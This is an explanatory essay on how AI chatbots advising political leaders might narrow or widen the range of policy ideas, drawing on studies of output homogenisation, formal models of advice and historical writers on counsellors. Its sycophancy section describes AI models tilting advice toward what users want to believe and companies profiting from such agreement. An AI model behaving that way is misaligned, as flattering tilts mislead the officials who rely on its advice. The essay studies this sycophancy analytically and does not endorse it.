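# AI advisers to political leaders and the range of policy ideas

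## What it would mean for AI advice to narrow political choice

In the summer of 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often uses the chatbots ChatGPT and LeChat, if only for "a second opinion". He asks them questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?", as Min reported in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (2025). Other ministers, legislators and their staff do much the same, and a handful of companies supply most of the systems they use. This reliance could shrink the range of policy ideas that reach the people who decide. It could also widen that range, since Kristersson's two questions are, on their face, requests for a wider view.

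An AI adviser is any AI system that a leader or a leader's staff consult for options, assessments or summaries relevant to a political decision. This includes a chatbot that a prime minister uses directly, and one that a junior official uses to summarise consultation responses for a minister who may not know that AI was involved.

### What advisers do for a leader

Leaders have too little time to read most of the material relevant to their decisions, let alone check it. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of Romanian lawmaking, lists those who help legislators with this work: staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks (organisations that research and promote policy).

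Advisers help put matters on the agenda. Someone has to tell a health minister that dentists are leaving the public service before she can have a policy about it. Advisers then list the options, assess the evidence for each, and draft the speech or the bill, where the choice of words often settles details that nobody debated. A chatbot can do most of this in a single reply. If a minister asks about the shortage of dentists, it will give her a list of remedies and some assessment of each, in finished prose.

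*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, points out that such a reply also determines what to leave out and what to present as consensus. Omissions from the list of options are probably the hardest to catch, because a minister can challenge a weak assessment or strike out a clumsy sentence, but nothing on the page shows that an option is missing.

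### How developers make a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models, which are programs trained to produce text. Developers feed the program a vast collection of books, web pages and other writing, and adjust its internal numbers until it assigns a high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. This stage produces a base model. To write, the program picks the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers at different times.

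A base model continues the text it is given. After the words "The best way to reduce homelessness is", it might continue in the style of a charity's leaflet, a landlord's letter to a newspaper or a sociology essay, because its training text contained all of these. Post-training turns it into an assistant with preferred ways of answering. Developers train it further on sample questions with good answers. They then have people or other programs compare pairs of its answers, and adjust it toward the ones judged better.

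For *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 for the best concrete pathway out of the climate crisis. The base version's answers included a call for social transformation that treated climate change as a problem of justice. The post-trained version recommended a rapid move to renewable energy together with carbon capture. Most officials would find the post-trained answer easier to use.

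Several features of this process make the answers that different users receive more alike, an effect researchers call homogenisation. The most obvious is that everyone who uses a given model draws on the same learned probabilities. Two ministries that consult the same chatbot are using the same program, whereas two housing economists would bring different training and personal biases. Prediction also favours the common over the rare. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that it smooths over outliers and reinforces the patterns that dominate the training text.

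Post-training seems to narrow output a good deal more. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger base models give no less varied output than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models do give less varied output. Human raters may be part of the reason. According to research that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews, they tend to prefer the more conventional of two equally correct answers. The same paper reports that narrowing is not inevitable, since some combinations of model and training data give output that is too varied.

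*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) asked the model Grok 4.6 whether governments should cancel student debt at scale, once for a user who leaned toward cancelling and once for a user who leaned against. Both answers began with "No" and described cancellation as a "poorly targeted transfer". If researchers for two rival parties had asked, both could have received the same phrase.

Switching to another company's model may not widen the range of advice much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different companies' models give strongly similar answers, though *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity is to be expected between any two answers to the same question. But one model doesn't necessarily give everyone the same advice. In small tests, AlgorithmWatch sometimes got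 the opposite verdict on the evidence just by naming a politician from a different party as the reader.

### Range within one office and across offices

The range of policy ideas can mean how many different ideas reach a single decision-maker (range within one office) or how much the ideas reaching different leaders, parties or countries differ (range across offices). AI advice could widen one range while narrowing the other.

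Two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, are both short of homes. Northland's housing officials are mostly economists, and they bring their minister three ideas: looser planning rules, a tax on vacant land, and vouchers for tenants. Southland's officials come from a public-works tradition, and they propose a state building programme, rent control, and housing cooperatives. Each minister sees three options, but the two countries together consider six.

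Now both ministries begin getting their options from the same AI adviser, which gives them the same five: looser planning rules, vouchers, state building, rent control, and factory-built homes. Each minister has gone from three options to five, including some that her own officials would never have raised, and can fairly say that AI broadened her thinking. Yet the two countries together now consider five ideas instead of six. Their lists, which used to differ, are identical, and neither includes the vacant-land tax or the cooperatives.

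Neither minister can see this loss from her own work alone. It matters because governments that try different policies can learn from each other's results, and because an idea that one country ignores can survive in another until someone wants it.

Ideological competition is rivalry between organised bodies of political ideas, each with its own advocates, for the attention of those who govern. It differs from the range of ideas on offer. A chatbot's list of twelve options has plenty of range but no competition, because nobody will come back next week to argue for an option the minister has passed over, as a trade union or a party's research institute would. Conversely, two parties can fight bitterly over a single tax rate while offering very few ideas.

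### Options, emphasis and values

In the housing example, the list of options changed. The emphasis can also shift while every option stays on the list, as when renewable energy gets nine paragraphs and changes in consumption get a line at the end. Peter and colleagues call a subject's prominence its topic saliency and measure it by how often the subject appears across many answers to the same question.

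Advice can also narrow the values people use to judge the options, even if the list of options and the emphasis stay the same. In one answer on student debt, Grok assessed cancellation for "fairness, efficiency, and problem-solving". A religious party might have asked what lenders owe to debtors, and a trade union might have asked how debt affects young workers' bargaining power. An adviser who scores every proposal by its cost per household still lets the minister choose any of them, but provides only one kind of reason for choosing.

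Narrowness is different from bias, which is a steady lean toward one side. Suppose an adviser answers every question about tax with one good argument for raising income tax and one for cutting it. That adviser is unbiased but narrow, because the minister will never hear of a tax on land. An adviser can also be biased without being narrow, if it describes ten options in full but recommends the same one every time. Peter and colleagues observe that research on whose opinions language models express has looked at bias but not at the breadth of ideas the models raise. A model could therefore pass a test of political balance and still give every government the same small set of ideas.

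Losing an idea can also be an improvement, if the idea was wrong. When doctors stopped blaming cholera on bad air, the range of advice about cholera shrank and patients were better off. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to separate this kind of improvement from a loss of variety among correct answers. They followed one family of models, Olmo 3, from the base model through post-training, and on tasks with checkable answers they worked out how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers. The share was more than 90 per cent on one set of programming problems and about 17 per cent on a test of following formatting instructions, where the rest of the loss was among correct answers.

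The difficulty for politics is that few policy questions have a known correct answer. Advisers may rightly converge on whether rent control reduces new building, which is largely a matter of evidence, but whether today's tenants should count for more than tomorrow's depends largely on values. Peter and colleagues accept that excluding some ideas is desirable, and concede that this leaves open who decides which ideas are valuable.

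A leader who asks a chatbot the same question five times does not get five independent opinions, and identical replies do not show that the answer is correct. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on questions that invite popular misconceptions, taking the most common of sixteen answers made the models less accurate than taking a single one, because the answers converged on the misconception.

### The effective number of options

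Counting the items on a list treats an idea that appears in one answer out of a hundred as equal to an idea that appears in nearly all of them. The effective number of options corrects for this. If $p_i$ is the share of all recommendations that go to option $i$, then

$$N = \frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_n^2}.$$

When $n$ options are equally common, $N$ equals $n$. When one option takes nearly everything, $N$ falls toward one.

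Suppose a hundred cities ask an adviser what to do about traffic. The adviser tells forty to charge drivers, thirty to run more buses, twenty to build roads and ten to stagger working hours. The squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.30, so the effective number, which is one divided by that sum, is 3.3. A second adviser tells 85 of the cities to charge drivers, ten to run more buses and five to build roads. The squares sum to 0.735, and the effective number is 1.4. The count of different recommendations is only one lower, at three instead of four, but the effective number is less than half what it was. The sum of squares is also roughly the chance that two cities picked at random got the same advice, which is 30 per cent with the first adviser and 74 per cent with the second.

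Published figures need careful reading because they depend on both the formula and the wording of the request. Several papers on language models use a formula based on entropy, which gives rare options more weight and would produce 3.6 and 1.7 for the two traffic advisers. Schaeffer and colleagues used the entropy formula on 750 answers to a request for a metaphor about time, sorted by what each answer compared time to, and got an effective number of 6.2. The figure fell to 1.9 when they excluded answers that offered several metaphors and kept those that gave only one. By the same logic, ministers may get a very different range of ideas from the same machine depending on whether they ask for options or ask what to do. No version of the formula measures how far apart the options are, so four variants of a fuel tax count as four options if whoever sorts the answers lists them separately.

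### The chain that the worry needs

The worry that AI advice will narrow political choice is best read as five claims, and it needs all of them:

1. Leaders and their staff rely on AI advisers for decisions that matter.
2. Few systems supply the advice.
3. The output of those systems is narrower than the advice it displaces.
4. The narrowing survives the staff, parties and parliaments that a policy has to pass through.
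5. The lost ideas were worth having.

An argument that depends on five claims is less likely to be right than it seems. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33 per cent ($0.8^5$). That is still high for a problem this serious. The claims can also be partly true, in which case the problem would be smaller but would not disappear.

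Leaders can use AI advisers without relying on them. A prime minister who asks a chatbot for a second opinion already has one, and governments can withdraw the tools. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026) reports that a ban on Swedish government employees using the browser versions of both chatbots took effect on 26 October 2026, amid security concerns about data processing. The number of suppliers mostly affects the range of ideas across offices. If each ministry had a different narrow adviser, each minister would see fewer ideas, but the ministers would still disagree.

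The right comparison for AI advice is with the advice the leader would otherwise have had, though it is easy to compare it instead with an ideal in which every school of thought is represented. A large finance ministry may otherwise have three rival departments and plenty of commissioned research, while a minister on a small island may have two overworked officials and a consultant's report. The same AI adviser could narrow the finance ministry's choice and widen the island minister's. Laboratory researchers rarely make this comparison. Peter and colleagues compare post-trained models with base models, and Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same prompts.

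Institutions might then counteract the narrowing, since an opposition's role is to disagree, but that depends on how many of the people in them consult the same models. AlgorithmWatch warns that if officials all prompt chatbots in similar ways, they may seem to agree only because the chatbots gave them similar answers, and a minister who sees five officials agree can't easily tell whether this has happened.

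It is hard to judge directly whether the lost ideas were worth having, because they are policies that nobody proposed. The closest substitute is to take ideas that once had few backers and later proved sound, and ask whether advisers at the time would have included them among the options.

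## What formal models say about relying on one adviser or several

In a simple case, a minister can calculate exactly how much agreement among advisers is worth. Suppose $n$ advisers each estimate the same number, such as the cost of a pension reform, and each is off by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared size of the error. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so averaging ten estimates cuts the variance to a tenth.

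Correlated error, the tendency of several advisers to be wrong in the same way on the same question, spoils this. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The square of the summed errors contains $n$ squared terms, which average $\sigma^2$ each, and $n(n-1)$ cross-terms, which average $r\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average estimate:

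$$\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

If the correlation between advisers is $r$, then $n$ of them are worth $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones. Ten advisers are worth about 1.6 independent ones when the correlation is 0.6, and about 3.6 when it is 0.2. The total can never exceed $1/r$, so adding more advisers soon makes little difference. At a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand advisers are worth fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

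Researchers have applied this formula to panels of language models that judge other programs' output or label data. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items out of 1,000, where independent errors would have produced less than one. Mixing suppliers seems to help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model family did not explain most shared errors. Its ten judges had a lower correlation, about 0.21, and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. These tasks have agreed answers, so the figures are only a rough guide to political advice. Human officials who went to the same universities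 and read the same reports also have correlated errors.

Accuracy matters as well as correlation. If the errors of ten human advisers have a correlation of 0.2, the average of their estimates has 28 per cent of the variance of a single adviser's estimate. One AI adviser would therefore be more accurate than that average if its typical error were less than about half the size of a single human's. A minister who only wants the best estimate of a cost may do well to rely on one very good source, provided it is not consistently biased in one direction. The case for consulting several people therefore has to rest on more than the accuracy gained by averaging.

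### Advisers with an interest in the outcome

Averaging assumes that advisers report what they believe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows the facts but wants a somewhat different decision.

Suppose a minister must choose the size of a reservoir. The right size, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her chief engineer knows $\theta$, but he always wants the reservoir to be bigger than that by an amount $b$, his bias. If she builds size $y$, her loss is $(y-\theta)^2$ and his is $(y-\theta-b)^2$. He can tell her anything without penalty, and she can't check it.

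If the minister believed every figure, the engineer would add $b$ to the true one. If she then subtracted $b$, he would add $2b$. So no exact figure is credible, even though she knows his bias precisely. Vague messages can be credible because they rule out small exaggerations. An engineer who can only call the need small, medium or large can only exaggerate by a whole category, which may produce a bigger reservoir than even he wants.

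For this example, Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, restate Crawford and Sobel's result as a formula. If the engineer uses $N$ different messages, the cut-points between them are at

$$a_n = \frac{n}{N} - 2n(N-n)b.$$

With a bias of 0.05 and three messages, the cut-points are at about 0.13 and 0.47. The minister's best choice is the middle of whichever category the engineer reports, so she builds at a size of about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. When the true need is 0.13, the engineer would like 0.18, which is halfway between the first two sizes, so he gains nothing by misreporting. He can credibly use at most three messages, because four would put the first cut-point at −0.05, below the smallest possible need. The top category, "large", then covers more than half of all cases. At a bias of 0.25, he can't credibly use even two messages, and the minister learns nothing.

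Crawford and Sobel's model may not apply to a chatbot. If training had made the chatbot add 0.05 to every figure, a minister who knew this could subtract 0.05 and lose no information. The problem in the model arises when the adviser changes its advice in response to the minister's correction, as a human aide would, or as a company might if it kept retraining its chatbot to be more persuasive.

Krishna and Morgan added a second expert. Both experts know the truth and speak in turn, each in front of the other. Suppose first that both want a bigger reservoir than the minister does, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. If she consults only the less biased expert, her average squared error is 0.0083. If she lets both influence her, the best she can do is 0.0247, about three times as large. The second expert wants even more than the first, so he has no reason to object when the first exaggerates,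 and she has to trust both of them less. Krishna and Morgan compare this to Gresham's law, with bad advice driving out good.

Now suppose a treasury official who wants a smaller reservoir speaks first, and the engineer with a bias of 0.05 speaks second. The minister follows the treasury official unless the engineer asks for at least 0.1 more. If the treasury official understates the need, the engineer will object and the reservoir will end up larger than the true need, which the treasury official likes even less than a reservoir of the right size. If the treasury official is honest, the engineer gains nothing by objecting, because his smallest effective objection would overshoot his own preference by as much as the honest figure falls short of it. The minister therefore learns the exact figure whenever it is below 0.9, whereas from the engineer alone she could learn only which of three categories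 it falls into.

This works however strongly the treasury official leans. But if both experts have a bias of 0.5 or more, the minister learns nothing, which Krishna and Morgan call the crossfire effect. When they paired an extreme expert with a more moderate one, the minister gained only if the moderate spoke last. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), reports that allowing rebuttals can bring out the whole truth when the experts lean in opposite directions.

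By this reasoning, a second chatbot might be a check on the first if it leans the other way, but not if it leans the same way. The reasoning also supports multiple advocacy, the political scientist Alexander George's term for having well-matched advocates of rival options argue before the leader. The advice to ignore a like-minded second expert is probably too strong, though, because real experts also know different things. Krishna and Morgan acknowledge this, but they gave both experts identical information to isolate the effect of strategy.

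*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies advisers who, unlike those experts, have to search for the facts. Their employer can reward them for the decision that results but not for their effort. Suppose a government could expand a railway, cut it back or leave it alone. There may be evidence for expanding and evidence for cutting, and a search for either kind succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the minister leaves the railway alone.

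She could hire one neutral investigator and pay him a bonus if his work leads to a change. Searching for evidence on one side gives him a 40 per cent chance of the bonus. Searching on both sides raises this only to 48 per cent ($2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$), because findings on both sides cancel out. He therefore has little reason to make the second search, and if he finds evidence on both sides, he has a reason to hide one side's. Or she could hire two advocates and pay each a bonus if their side wins. Searching raises each advocate's chance of a bonus from zero to 24 per cent, while the investigator's second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the same bonus buys much more effort from an advocate. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the argument to contracts that pay for the information itself, and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

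This argument for human advocates is weaker when the alternative is an AI adviser. A minister's aide can take a minute to ask a chatbot for evidence on both sides, without offering a bonus for either search. But some of the best evidence isn't in any model's training text, such as what a rail union's members tell it about which signals fail.

### Searching for a solution as a team

All the models above assume that the possible decisions are known in advance. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, look at advisers who have to search for a solution. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a value, and the aim is to find the highest. A problem-solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. The solver with the list 12, 4, 13 checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if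 the value is higher, then does the same with 4 and 13, and repeats the list until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. From the 6,840 possible solvers, Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best individual performers with a team of ten picked at random, and the random team did better. Their explanation is that the best performers tend to resemble one another.

They also offered a theorem that Page later summed up as "diversity trumps ability". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has almost no content. It assumes that every solver working alone sometimes stops short of the best point, that whenever one solver gets stuck, another can improve on its solution, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. These assumptions directly imply that the full collection always succeeds and that copies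 of the best solver sometimes fail.

Thompson illustrated the proof with six solvers. Fifty random picks from the six will almost certainly include all of them, while the best fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. The first group therefore performs better, but no employer faces that choice, because job applicants are not identical. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it, in which two solutions have equal value.

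Thompson then reran the simulation and reproduced the original result, but teams chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the experiment shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes more mildly that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't show when.

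Thompson's objection about copies is weaker for AI advisers than for job applicants. She points out that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do. Ministries that all consult the same chatbot are closer to the ten copies, though randomness in its word choice makes the copies imperfect. So despite her critique, a team of near-duplicates still tends to get stuck where any one of them would. This modest point does not support the much stronger claim that a varied group of mediocre advisers will beat one excellent adviser.

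The solvers in Hong and Page's model also agree on the value of every possible solution, so each can recognise another's improvement and build on it. Northland's economists and Southland's public-works officials would disagree about whether replacing a state building programme with vouchers is an improvement.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The common objection is that when the algorithm fails, it fails for everyone at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without any unusual failure, and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

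In the main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

The firm that hires first does best with the algorithm. If the second firm also uses it, that firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas if it uses its own evaluator, it will often get that evaluator's first choice. Under fairly common conditions, this is worth some loss of accuracy. At a certain level of algorithmic accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method. Just above that level, each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, even though both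 would do better on average if both used humans. This happens because a firm that adopts the algorithm is more likely to take a strong candidate its rival would have wanted, and it has no reason to consider its rival's loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired was about 4 per cent lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. The paradox arises when the algorithm is only a little better than people, while a much better algorithm helps everyone. The paradox also depends on how the errors arise. In one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. In another,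 with 15 candidates, a firm could do better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate independent one.

Later work expresses relatively little concern about monoculture in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that there seems to be no grave risk to overall welfare. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Raghavan himself, writing with Hedden, doubts the common objection that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere.

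When the model is applied to governments, the firms stand for governments and the candidates for policies. It fits poorly mainly because two governments can adopt the same carbon tax, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. The second government doesn't have to settle for the algorithm's second choice, so the loss disappears. The model fits better where governments compete for something only one can have, such as a battery factory that two regions want. It might also fit two opposition parties looking for an issue nobody has claimed. Even there, the model assumes that everyone gets an identical ranking and that a candidate is worth the same to each firm. But chatbots vary their answers, and a policy that suits one country may be useless in another.

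Governments that share an adviser can still lose out by trying the same policy. Suppose that policy A has a 60 per cent chance of working and policy B has a 50 per cent chance, that the two chances are independent, and that whatever works in Northland also works in Southland. An accurate adviser will recommend A to both countries, which gives them a 60 per cent chance of finding a policy that works. If one of them tries B instead, the chance that at least one policy works is 80 per cent ($1 - 0.4 \times 0.5$), and a country whose policy fails can later copy the other's success. But the country that tries B accepts worse odds at the start, so each would prefer the other to do it. This seems a better reason than the hiring paradox to worry about governments sharing an adviser, although it depends on governments noticing and copying each other's successes.

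### An adviser that aims to please

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, model an AI whose lean depends on the user, unlike the engineer, who wanted a bigger reservoir whoever the minister was. The AI knows more than the user about some fact that affects the user's welfare. It aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. The second aim gives it a reason to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Researchers call such behaviour in real chatbots sycophancy.

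A sophisticated user, in Egorov and Sonin's sense, expects the tilt and corrects for the predictable part of it. She still learns less than she would from a neutral adviser, because the AI's answers also respond less to the facts. Suppose a chatbot rates a proposed rail line for a minister who wants to build it. If the chatbot only added two points to every rating on a ten-point scale, she could subtract them. But if it gives an eight both to lines that deserve a three and to lines that deserve a six, she can't work out from the rating which kind hers is.

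Naive users underestimate the AI's incentive to please them. They mistake its attempts to please for information, so their political preferences distort their beliefs about facts. Two naive ministers from rival parties could ask about the same rail line and end up disagreeing more, each with more confidence. Egorov and Sonin show that this can produce polarisation and radicalisation.

The distortion does most harm when users' beliefs diverge from what they want. The minister most at risk is therefore one who wants the rail line but suspects that it will lose money, because the AI can soothe her doubts. In the usual picture of an echo chamber, by contrast, the worst-affected people are those whose beliefs already match their politics.

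Better-informed users receive more informative and less tilted advice in this model, which suggests that a ministry with good analysts would also get better advice from a chatbot. That result may not hold in other models. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model her own information, and found that this might make the expert's messages less informative. Similarly, in Egorov and Sonin's model, people's sophistication can improve how they interpret advice but make the advice itself worse.

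A simpler model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for sophisticated users. Two people start with different beliefs, and an AI with some evidence of its own advises both, leaning toward each person's view. Suppose their initial estimates are +1 and −1, the evidence points on average to 0, and each person gives it the same weight as their own belief. Honest advice moves them to +0.5 and −0.5, halving the gap. If the AI tilts its message by 0.5 toward each person and both expect this, they correct for it and still end at +0.5 and −0.5. If neither notices, they end at +0.75 and −0.75. An unnoticed tilt of more than 1 would leave them further apart than they started.

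Sycophancy can therefore have opposite effects on the range of ideas across leaders' offices and the range within each office. Accurate advice from a shared source draws leaders' beliefs together. Flattery that leaders do not notice preserves some of their differences because it gives each leader more of what she already thought, but it does not widen the range of ideas within her own office.

Companies may have a reason to supply advice that agrees with users even if users don't reward agreement. In Cheng and Reshidi (2026), *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, a company wants its model to look as reliable as it advertises, and users check some of the answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company does best when the model shifts some of its answers toward what the user already believes. If users check at a constant rate, it does best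 when the model exaggerates in the other direction. Complete honesty is not the company's best policy under any pattern of checking. Officials who look up only the answers that surprise them, to save time, would be encouraging agreement.

### What the models assume leaders want

Most of these models assume a leader who wants to get the answer right. The minister in the reservoir example loses only when the reservoir is the wrong size. A real minister might know that the right size is 0.7 and still choose 0.4, because a bigger reservoir would flood a valley where many swing voters live. Better advice about the right size would not change her decision.

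Some leaders want support for a decision they have already made. Five chatbots with a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as one and a half independent opinions, but a minister may still want all five so she can tell parliament that every system she consulted agreed with her. Krishna and Morgan's advice to seek out an expert with the opposite lean doesn't help her, because she would prefer a second expert who leans the same way. Leaders may also prefer not to know something if knowing it would oblige them to act.

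Kleinberg and Raghavan judge the outcome by the two firms' combined results. Rival parties don't combine their results, and an opposition may gain when the government picks a bad policy. Even allied governments rarely choose a riskier policy so that others can learn from it.

The models also assume that the leader's aims are fixed before anyone speaks, but in politics advisers often change those aims. The minister in the example wants a reservoir of the right size, but her voters want water in August, and mending leaky pipes might give them that more cheaply. Neither the engineer nor the treasury official can tell her so, because in the model they can only talk about a number between 0 and 1.

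## What history shows about rulers and their counsellors

Those who wrote about advising kings worried mainly about fear, flattery and rivalry, which formal models of advice have little room for. The Arthashastra, an Indian manual of statecraft traditionally attributed to Kautilya, warns a king that even parrots and mynas might repeat what they overhear in his council. McClish and Olivelle (2012), in *The Arthaśāstra*, argue that Kautilya compiled it from older treatises two to four centuries after the emperor Chandragupta took the throne in about 320 BCE.

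### Three or four counsellors

In book 1, chapter 15 of the Arthashastra, Kautilya reports a dispute among earlier authorities about whom a king should consult. Bharadvaja wanted the king to decide secret matters alone, because every counsellor has counsellors of his own and the secret passes down the chain. Vishalaksha replied that one man's deliberation never succeeds, and that a king should listen even to a child who talks sense. Parashara objected that this gathers advice without protecting the secret, and suggested asking counsellors about an invented case that resembles the real one. Pishuna answered that people respond carelessly when asked about a remote case, and wanted the king to consult whoever was competent in each undertaking. Kautilya thought there would be no end to that, and settled on three or four counsellors.

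Kautilya argues that a single counsellor does as he pleases, with nobody to check him, and may be no help on a hard question. Two counsellors can combine to control the king, or quarrel and ruin the business. Among three or four, either outcome is much less likely. With more than four, the king finds it hard to reach a decision or keep it secret. Kautilya lets him consult fewer when the time, the place or the matter requires it. He also tells the king to question his counsellors both separately and together, and to find out the reasons for their different opinions.

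So the number of counsellors is a compromise between hearing a range of advice and keeping secrets. For the larger council of ministers, where secrecy mattered less, rival schools prescribed twelve, sixteen or twenty members, and Kautilya allowed as many as the work required. He added that the god Indra has only two eyes but is called thousand-eyed because a thousand sages sit on his council.

Governments still make this trade-off when they restrict chatbots for fear of leaks, as Sweden did. Kautilya's objection to having two counsellors applies less well to chatbots, because he assumed the counsellors would have their own interests and could collude. Two chatbots that a minister consults separately can't collude, but they can give her the same wrong answer because they learned from similar text. Kautilya recommended questioning counsellors separately, partly as a check on collusion, but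 this doesn't stop chatbots from making the same mistake.

### Hiding what the ruler wants

Han Fei, a prince of the small Chinese state of Han in the third century BCE, had a bad stutter and put his advice to rulers in writing. He warned that if a ruler reveals his desires, "his ministers will put on the mask that pleases him" (Watson's translation, *Han Feizi*). Han Fei advised the ruler to hide his likes and dislikes, let ministers make their proposals, then reward those whose results matched their words and punish the rest. Watson explains that a minister deserved punishment even if he did more than his office called for.

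Han Fei's rule that a minister be punished whenever the result differs from his proposal should discourage flattery and empty promises. It would probably also discourage new ideas, since it gives a minister good reason to propose only what he is certain to achieve. Han Fei also told the ruler to assign one man to each office and not to let the men talk to each other, which makes plots harder but leaves the ruler with one opinion on each subject. And he refused to call anyone loyal who strongly criticised the sovereign. A ruler who followed this advice would get honest reports on how well his policies were working, but hear very little about whether he should change them.

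A minister can hide her wishes more easily from a chatbot than from an aide who has watched her for ten years. She can leave her opinion out of the question and start a new conversation each time, although asking for "the case for the new rail line" still reveals what she wants. The second half of Han Fei's method, holding advisers to their results, is harder to apply. A model has no post to lose if its forecast fails, and people usually rate its answers during training long before anyone could know how the policy turned out.

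A rival adviser ended Han Fei's own career. The king of Qin admired Han Fei's essays and received him with delight, but Li Si, a minister who had studied alongside Han Fei, persuaded the king that a prince of Han would always side with Han. Li Si then sent Han Fei poison in prison, and he drank it in 233 BCE.

### The prince who has to ask

Machiavelli argues in *The Prince* that a ruler can protect himself from flatterers only by showing that the truth does not offend him, but that he loses respect if everyone may tell him the truth. He advises the prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only on matters the prince raises. The prince must therefore ask about everything, listen patiently, and then decide alone. Machiavelli's bad example is the emperor Maximilian, who told nobody his plans. When the people around him discovered what he was doing and objected, he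 gave way and undid one day what he had done the day before.

A chatbot is close to the counsellor Machiavelli wanted, since it generally responds only when asked and will answer questions about nearly anything. The weakness is that the ruler's questions limit the advice. A finance minister who has never heard of a land value tax won't ask about one, though she may learn of it by asking a broad enough question.

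Machiavelli also called it an infallible rule that a prince who is not wise cannot be well advised. If he consults many people, each will pursue his own interests, and the prince will be unable to reconcile their advice or recognize the self-interest behind it. The only exception is a prince who happens to leave everything to one very prudent man, and that man would soon take the state from him.

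If this is right, AI advice will most help leaders who were already good at taking advice. Part of the argument depends on counsellors having interests of their own, and a chatbot has no personal wealth to increase. But the rest still applies, because a leader who can't tell a good argument from a bad one gains little from hearing more of both. Such a leader may be tempted to rely on a single adviser for everything, as in Machiavelli's exception.

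### The emperor who rewarded his critics

Imperial China had officials whose main job was to criticise the emperor. The South China Morning Post notes that most emperors ignored or punished these officials, and that many of the officials kept quiet out of fear. The famous exception is Taizong of the Tang dynasty (reigned 626 to 649). His best-known critic, Wei Zheng, had earlier advised Taizong's older brother and rival for the throne. Taizong mentioned more than two hundred communications from Wei. ChinaFile's *A Thousand Yes-Men Cannot Equal One Honest Advisor* reports that when Wei died, the emperor praised him as a mirror in which he could see his own successes and failures.

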